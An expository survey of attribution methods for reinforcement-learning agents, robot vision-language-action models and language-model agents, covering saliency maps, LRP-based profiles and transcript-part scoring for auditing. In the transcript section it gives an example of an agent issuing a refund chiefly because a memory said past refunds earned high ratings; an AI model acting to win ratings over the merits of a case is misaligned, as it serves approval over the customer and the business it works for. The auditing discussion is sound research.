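A and B match on each log, so their models don't differ in this respect. A and C are 42 points apart on their own logs (74% and 32%). The difference between their models accounts for 12 of those points, the average of 18 on A's log and 6 on C's. The difference between their logs accounts for the other 30, the average of 36 for A's model and 24 for C's. The two averages add up to 42 because this is a Shapley calculation with the model and the log as its two players.

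Scoring one agent on another's log has drawbacks. If agent A never enters dark rooms, its scores on the dark rooms in agent B's log describe behaviour that won't occur unless someone puts A in one. And if an agent's input includes its own past actions, the other log contains the other agent's actions instead. An agent's profile on its own log is still the right one for finding which inputs it relies on in its actual work.

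### Untested claims about game-playing agents

People usually study such agents one moment at a time, with a *saliency map*, a picture of the attribution scores laid over the input. In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) checked how well researchers had supported the conclusions they drew from these maps. They found 46 claims about agents' behaviour in 11 papers. Of these, 40 went beyond where the agent "looks" and proposed an explanation, but only 3 came with further experimental evidence. Two of those three experiments changed what the agent saw, and the other only collected more maps.

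Atrey and colleagues' main example is Breakout, an Atari game in which a paddle bounces a ball against rows of bricks. Saliency maps show high scores around the tunnel that forms in the bricks, which fits a popular explanation that agents learn to dig a tunnel and aim at it. If that explanation were right, mirroring the brick pattern should have moved the high scores to the new tunnel, but the same pattern of scores did not appear there. They conclude that saliency maps are good for suggesting hypotheses but not for confirming them.

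They also recommend changing the state of the game instead of its pixels, since the game would never produce a blurred patch. This seems right, but the Breakout test only compares attribution maps with each other. The scores may have changed because the agent doesn't recognise the new tunnel, or because the attribution method responds to something else in the picture. Recording where the paddle goes would be a more direct test of whether the agent recognises the tunnel.

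Gradient scores can suggest a plausible but wrong explanation of what an agent is doing. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning for Assisting Air Traffic Controllers*, Mehmeti, Gigante and Venticinque (2025) trained an agent to steer an aircraft around a no-fly zone. In a sample episode, the gradient scores of the zone's coordinates peaked as the aircraft passed the zone, and the scores of the target's coordinates rose afterwards. The paper interprets this as the agent's priorities shifting from safety to its goal. But the zone never moves, so its coordinates are the same at every step and carry no information. The agent could have learned to avoid the zone from the aircraft's position alone. SHAP, with the log as background, would give both of the zone's coordinates a score of exactly zero.

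### The hierarchical attention profile

Beylier, Selder and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, respond to this criticism with a framework of five parts:

1. Pool the attribution scores into a profile, with one number per object or channel.
2. Compare agents that differ in one known respect, such as the learning algorithm.
3. Test the agents' behaviour to see whether the profile predicts it.
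4. Track the profile throughout training.
5. Repeat the analysis with other attribution methods.

The profile maps each pixel to an object, such as the ball or the paddle, or each input to a channel, such as vision or *proprioception* (the sense of the body's own position and movement). The scores come from LRP, which runs in two stages. The first passes the output score back to the neurons of the last hidden layer and keeps the smallest set S of neurons that accounts for at least 90% of it. The second starts from each of these neurons and passes one unit of relevance back to the input. For object j, with X as the set of inputs, the profile is

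$$h(o_j) = \frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{x \in X}\sum_{k \in S} R_k^{(\text{output})}(x)\, R_j^{(k)}(x)$$

where the first R is neuron k's relevance to the output and the second is the part of neuron k's unit that reaches object j. In an invented example, two neurons have relevances of 6 and 3 out of 10. The ball gets 0.3 of the first neuron's unit and 0.7 of the second's, so its score for this input is 6 × 0.3 + 3 × 0.7 = 3.9.

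The pooled score is a mean of signed sums, so it can hide positive and negative effects that cancel. This is less of a concern in the games, where the LRP rule counts only positive contributions, than in the body simulation, where the rule also subtracts negative ones. Inputs that produce large outputs also count for more in the mean.

Beylier and colleagues scored every agent on the same 50 inputs per environment so that the agents' own behaviour would not affect the comparison. They took three inputs from each of 10 trained and 10 untrained agents and kept 50 of the 60. All the agents that supplied game inputs used one algorithm, A2C, so agents using other algorithms were scored partly on inputs from other agents' play. The researchers therefore repeated the Breakout analysis with new inputs collected at each measurement. The final profiles and the overall course of training were similar.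 The main differences were in how strongly agents trained with two other algorithms, DQN and QR-DQN, responded to the ball and bricks partway through training.

That is reassuring for Breakout, but it was the only game they checked this way. The inputs also had to show every object without overlaps, which may exclude some important moments, such as the ball touching a paddle.

### Four learning algorithms

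The first case study compares A2C, PPO, DQN and QR-DQN on four Atari games, with ten agents per algorithm and game, all with the same network architecture. In all the Breakout agents, the shares of the bricks and the score display fell early in training and those of the ball and paddle rose, before the agents' results improved noticeably.

The bricks' share later climbed to about 60% for DQN and QR-DQN but stayed near 20% for A2C and PPO. Skill doesn't explain the difference, because QR-DQN scored about 400 points, like A2C and PPO, while DQN scored about 200.

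The behavioural test recoloured the bricks and measured the relative change in reward, where −1 means the agent earns nothing. DQN and QR-DQN came close to −1 during training, while A2C and PPO stayed near 0. Recolouring a similar number of pixels in the score display and the wall had no measurable effect on any agent. This is strong evidence that the difference in profiles reflects a real difference in reliance.

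An input's share alone is also a poor guide to how much an agent relies on it. The agents trained with A2C and PPO still gave the bricks about 20%, yet recolouring the bricks didn't hurt their play. Part of that 20% may come from the bricks' size. In a separate test on Pong, doubling the size of the ball raised its share even in an untrained network, which can't have learned to track it.

A likely cause of the difference is the *replay buffer*, a store of past experience that DQN and QR-DQN reuse in training. Larger buffers raised the bricks' share from about 25% to 60%. DQN agents with small buffers also coped better with recoloured bricks, though the effect was weaker for QR-DQN.

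In all four games, profiles were more alike within an algorithm than between algorithms. Separation ranged from 0.80 for Pong to 0.93 for Ms. Pac-Man, on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (complete). The p-value was 0.01 each time, the lowest possible with 99 random shuffles.

### Rewards in Pong

The second case study uses three versions of Pong. The first has one ball. The second adds a ball that earns no points, and in the third the extra ball earns a point for every hit and loses one for every miss. Beylier and colleagues trained 50 agents on each version. The extra ball had a larger share of the attribution than the original ball when it affected the score, and a smaller share when it didn't. The profiles of these two groups of agents were almost completely separate (0.97).

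Twenty agents from each version then went through 100 trials in which an agent could reach only one of the two balls. The agents mostly went for the ball with the larger share in their profiles. Agents trained with the worthless ball still chased it sometimes, which matches the share it kept. Agents trained with the balls' colours swapped showed the same pattern.

The paper attributes the change to the rewards, but some of it could come from how the ball moves. According to the appendix, when the extra ball gives a reward, it also passes through the opponent's paddle instead of bouncing off it.

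### A simulated arm

In the third case study, the agent controls a simulated human arm with 26 muscles. In one task, it uses a joystick to park a remote-control car. Proprioception's share of the pooled attribution rose while the agent was learning to reach the joystick, and vision's share rose once the reward depended on parking the car.

In the other task, a screen shows a colour and the agent has to press the matching button. Proprioception kept a larger share than vision. Since the buttons never moved, the agent could memorise where they were and look only at the screen. Beylier and colleagues suspected that it had overfitted to proprioception, a redundant channel, so they trained ten new agents with buttons that shifted randomly by 10 cm. The buttons' share was significantly higher in these agents (p = 0.009).

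This supports their explanation less firmly than it seems to, because the agents with moving buttons had barely learned the task. They had an average score of −4.5, compared with 76.4 for the others. A better test would be to move the buttons for the original agents. If those agents pressed the old positions, that would show the overfitting directly, but the paper doesn't report such a test.

| Finding | Behavioural test | Other attribution methods |
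|---|---|---|
| DQN and QR-DQN rely heavily on the bricks | recolouring the bricks ruined their play | gradient, SmoothGrad and blurring agree |
| Algorithms have distinct profiles | tested only for the bricks in Breakout | all three agree |
| Pong agents favour the ball that pays | agents chose that ball more often | all three agree, less sharply |
| The arm neglects buttons that never move | retraining only | gradient agrees, but not conclusively |
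| Parking shifts from proprioception to vision | none | not repeated |

The methods agree on patterns but not on exact figures. SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input, gave the bricks a larger share in A2C and PPO than the other methods did. In Pong, all the methods except LRP put more than 60% of their scores on the background, which the profile leaves out.

### Robots that follow instructions

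Many recent robots run *vision-language-action models*, which take camera images, a written instruction and often joint positions, and output movements. Several 2026 papers suggest that these models use the images far more than the instruction. Most of this evidence comes from removing or changing one of these inputs, not from attribution.

Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026), in *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, replaced the instruction with an empty one and let the robot carry out whole tasks in a simulator called LIBERO. These are the success rates with the normal instruction and the empty one:

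| Model | Goal tasks | Object tasks | Spatial tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 90% → 6% | 92% → 22% | 88% → 62% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 99% → 12% | 99% → 96% | 92% → 58% |
| X-VLA | 99% → 10% | 99% → 60% | 96% → 48% |

In the goal tasks, the same scene allows several goals, so only the instruction identifies the right one, and every model fails without it. Grant and colleagues conclude that language matters mainly when the scene is ambiguous. OpenVLA-OFT's results fit this well, because the model hardly needs the instruction on the object tasks.

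π0.5 fits less well. OpenVLA-OFT's 96% shows that the scene can be enough to identify the object task, yet π0.5 falls to 22%. Either π0.5 uses the instruction even where it is redundant, or an empty instruction is so unfamiliar that it disrupts the model. Swapping in another valid instruction would help to tell these apart.

*LangForce* (2026) reports that a model trained on images alone succeeded in 44.6% of attempts on 24 kitchen tasks, against 47.8% for one trained with instructions. The small difference shows that the instruction is barely needed for these tasks, because the scene nearly determines the task. It doesn't show how much the model trained with instructions relies on them.

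Changing the image can also override the instruction. In *LA4VLA* (2026), opposite instructions normally sent the robot's arm to clearly different places. When the researchers swapped in another image of the same scene, a measure of that separation fell from 0.55 to 0.05.

These models make at least some use of language. The review *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) cites a finding that rewording the instruction lowers success by 22 to 52 points. Rewording couldn't hurt a model that ignored the instruction, so the tested model responds to the words without reliably understanding them.

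The evidence on attribution itself is thin and mixed. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (Wulff and Cangelosi, 2026) compares two ways of tracing the instruction's effect inside a model. *Activation patching* copies internal values from one run into another and measures the change in output. *Attribution patching* estimates that change from gradients, which takes much less computation. The estimates closely matched the measured changes for GR00T N1.7 but not for π0.5, so attribution scores for π0.5 need to be checked against real interventions.

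Language can also influence the action indirectly. *VLA-Trace* (2026) separates the direct and indirect routes by blocking attention either between image and instruction tokens or from the action tokens to one of those two groups. If the image tokens have already absorbed the instruction, an action token can use it without attending to the instruction tokens. A score computed midway through the network would then attribute the instruction's influence to the image.

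### Joint positions and the size of a share

Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *A Causality-aware Infer-diagnose-refine Framework*, come closest to a pooled profile for robots. They also use channel removal, replacing either the images or the joint positions with zeros at every step and measuring how far the predicted action moves. They then average these effects over all steps and calculate the images' share of the total. They keep the instruction fixed and don't score it.

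These are their results for X-VLA in three settings:

| Setting | Effect of images | Effect of joint positions | Image share |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO | 0.67 | 1.59 | 29.6% |
| CALVIN | 0.61 | 0.60 | 50.4% |
| SIMPLER, Google robot (visual matching) | 0.99 | 0.07 | 93.4% |

Zhang and colleagues describe X-VLA as dominated by proprioception in LIBERO and by vision with the Google robot. The profile changed mainly because the model responded much less to joint positions with the Google robot. Their effect fell to less than a twentieth of its LIBERO value, while the effect of the images rose by only about half. If the effect of the joint positions had stayed at 1.59, the image share with the Google robot would have been 38%. The two settings involve different robots and logs, so the table can't be used to tell whether the cause is the robot, the scenes or the movements.

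An input channel can have a large effect on a model's actions without making the model much more successful. Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Should Vision-Language-Action Models Use Proprioceptive State?*, retrained π0.5 with and without the robot's state (its joint and position data). Without the state, the model succeeded in 54.6% of attempts on 45 simple tasks. Five ways of adding the current state raised this to between 55.7% and 57.7%, and only the largest gain was statistically clear. On longer tasks, adding the last eight states by the best method raised success from 28.4% to 39.0%, so a history of states seems more useful than the current one alone.

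Averages over steps can also understate how much a model relies on the instruction. Suppose an instruction has a share of 60% during the first 10 steps, while the arm chooses an object, and 2% during the next 190, when the arm is already next to that object. Its mean share is only 4.9%, although a different instruction would have changed the whole episode. After step 10, the arm's position carries the information the instruction supplied. Scores on a recorded log hold the earlier steps fixed, so they omit this indirect effect. Grant and colleagues' tests include it because the robot acts out the whole task. Pooling the first steps separately, or splitting episodes into phases, is therefore worthwhile. Zhang and colleagues found that the image share changes around the moments when the gripper opens and closes.

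### Scoring the parts of a transcript

An agent built on a language model leaves a transcript of everything it read and wrote. Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Why Behind the Action*, divide a transcript into parts of five types: user messages, the agent's reasoning, tool calls, observations such as tool output, and memory. To explain one action, they reveal the parts in their original order and record the log-probability of that action after each one. A part's score is the gain when it appears:

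$$g_i = \log p(\text{action} \mid C_1, \dots, C_i) - \log p(\text{action} \mid C_1, \dots, C_{i-1})$$

In one of their examples, a customer asks about a late parcel and the agent issues a refund. The cause is a memory that earlier refunds had earned high ratings. With invented numbers, the calculation might look like this:

| Part revealed | Log-probability of the refund | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| The customer's question | −9 | |
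| Memory of well-rated refunds | −4 | +5 |
| Tool output: the parcel is late | −3.5 | +0.5 |
| The agent's reasoning | −0.5 | +3 |

The gains add up to 8.5, the total change after the question. Qian and colleagues then score each sentence in the highest-scoring parts by how much the log-probability falls when it is removed and how well the sentence on its own supports the action.

Because the method uses only one order, the first of two parts with the same information gets all the credit, whereas Shapley values would divide the credit between them. The evidence so far is also limited to eight transcripts that the researchers constructed, each analysed separately.

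Liu, Venkateswaran and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Agent Actions Through Query-Conditioned Attribution*, object that one action can have several sources. For example, an airline agent may cancel a booking because of the company's policy and the customer's confirmation, but take the booking number from the customer's first request. Their benchmark therefore contains 1,396 specific questions, such as which policy governed an action or where a value came from.

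One gradient-based method takes the question into account and uses gradients from small open models. On the main test set, its top-ranked part of the input was the correct source for 38% to 57% of questions, depending on the small model. Removing one part at a time found the correct source for 32% to 45%. It also took about 41 model runs per question, compared with two runs and one backward pass for the gradient-based method.

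But this benchmark counts a source as correct if a reader can trace it in the text, which Liu and colleagues distinguish from what happened inside the acting model. The scores also come from models other than the acting one, so two agents that produced the same transcript would get the same scores even if they relied on different parts of it. The method is therefore suited to finding evidence for an audit, but not to comparing how much two agents rely on each source.

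Hou, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *LMLineage*, come closer to profiling models by source type, but they measure similarity instead of influence. Their system matches each sentence an agent writes to the most similar passage in its inputs, and might label a sentence, for example, 72% user message and 28% the model's own knowledge. They mention that some models consistently lean towards the inputs and others towards their own knowledge, but give no figures. Similarity can miss important influences, such as the instruction "do not delete anything", which can prevent an action without resembling anything the agent writes.

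### Pooling by type over many transcripts

None of these three papers combines influence scores by type into a profile over many transcripts. The methods from earlier sections suggest how one could do it:

1. Pick one action at random from each transcript, since steps from the same transcript are not independent.
2. Label every earlier part by type.
3. Treat each type as a single player. With five types, there are 32 combinations to run per action, or 32,000 for 1,000 transcripts.
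4. Replace an absent type with similar content from another transcript, so that a tool call doesn't end up with no reply.
5. Average the absolute scores, and report separately how often each type is present.

The first obstacle is length. A tool can return a whole web page, while the user's message may be a few lines. Suppose a web page has 10,000 tokens that score 0.001 each, and the user's message has 100 tokens that score 0.05 each:

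| Rule for combining tokens | Web page | User's message | Web page's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 10 | 5 | 67% |
| Sum divided by the square root of the length | 0.1 | 0.5 | 17% |
| Average | 0.001 | 0.05 | 2% |

Liu and colleagues use the square root as a compromise, which improved their method's ranking of the correct source with two of their small models and worsened it with the third. Similarity scores have the same problem. When Hou and colleagues compared each output sentence with every input sentence, a web page with thousands of sentences usually contained a close match by chance. Taking only the best passage from each document raised accuracy from about 50% to 73%. When measuring influence, treating each type as one player avoids counting tokens.

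Repetition is harder to deal with. A booking number may appear in the user's message, the agent's reasoning, a tool call and the tool's reply. Hiding just one copy changes little, as Yuan and colleagues found with repeated facts in documents. Testing whether the agent needs the number at all requires hiding every copy.

The agent's own earlier text is the hardest input to score. In the refund example, suppose the probability of the refund is 90%. If we delete the memory but keep the reasoning that followed from it, the probability might fall only to 85%. If the agent has to write new reasoning without the memory, it might fall to 20%. The first drop measures the memory's direct effect on the action, and the second also includes its effect through the reasoning. A profile based only on direct effects would attribute the action mostly to the agent's reasoning and make memory look harmless.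 The second kind of score is the one to use for deciding whether to let an agent keep its memory, but it requires new text for every combination of inputs, and several samples of each because the text varies.

The mix of input types also changes as a transcript grows. The first action may follow only a user message, while the thirtieth follows dozens of tool outputs, so an agent that takes more steps will tend to show a lower share of attribution for the user's message. Comparing actions at the same step reduces this problem. Another way to compare two agents is to cut their transcripts at a chosen step and have both models continue from the same beginnings. Half of those beginnings should come from each agent, because a model may respond differently to reasoning that it didn't write.
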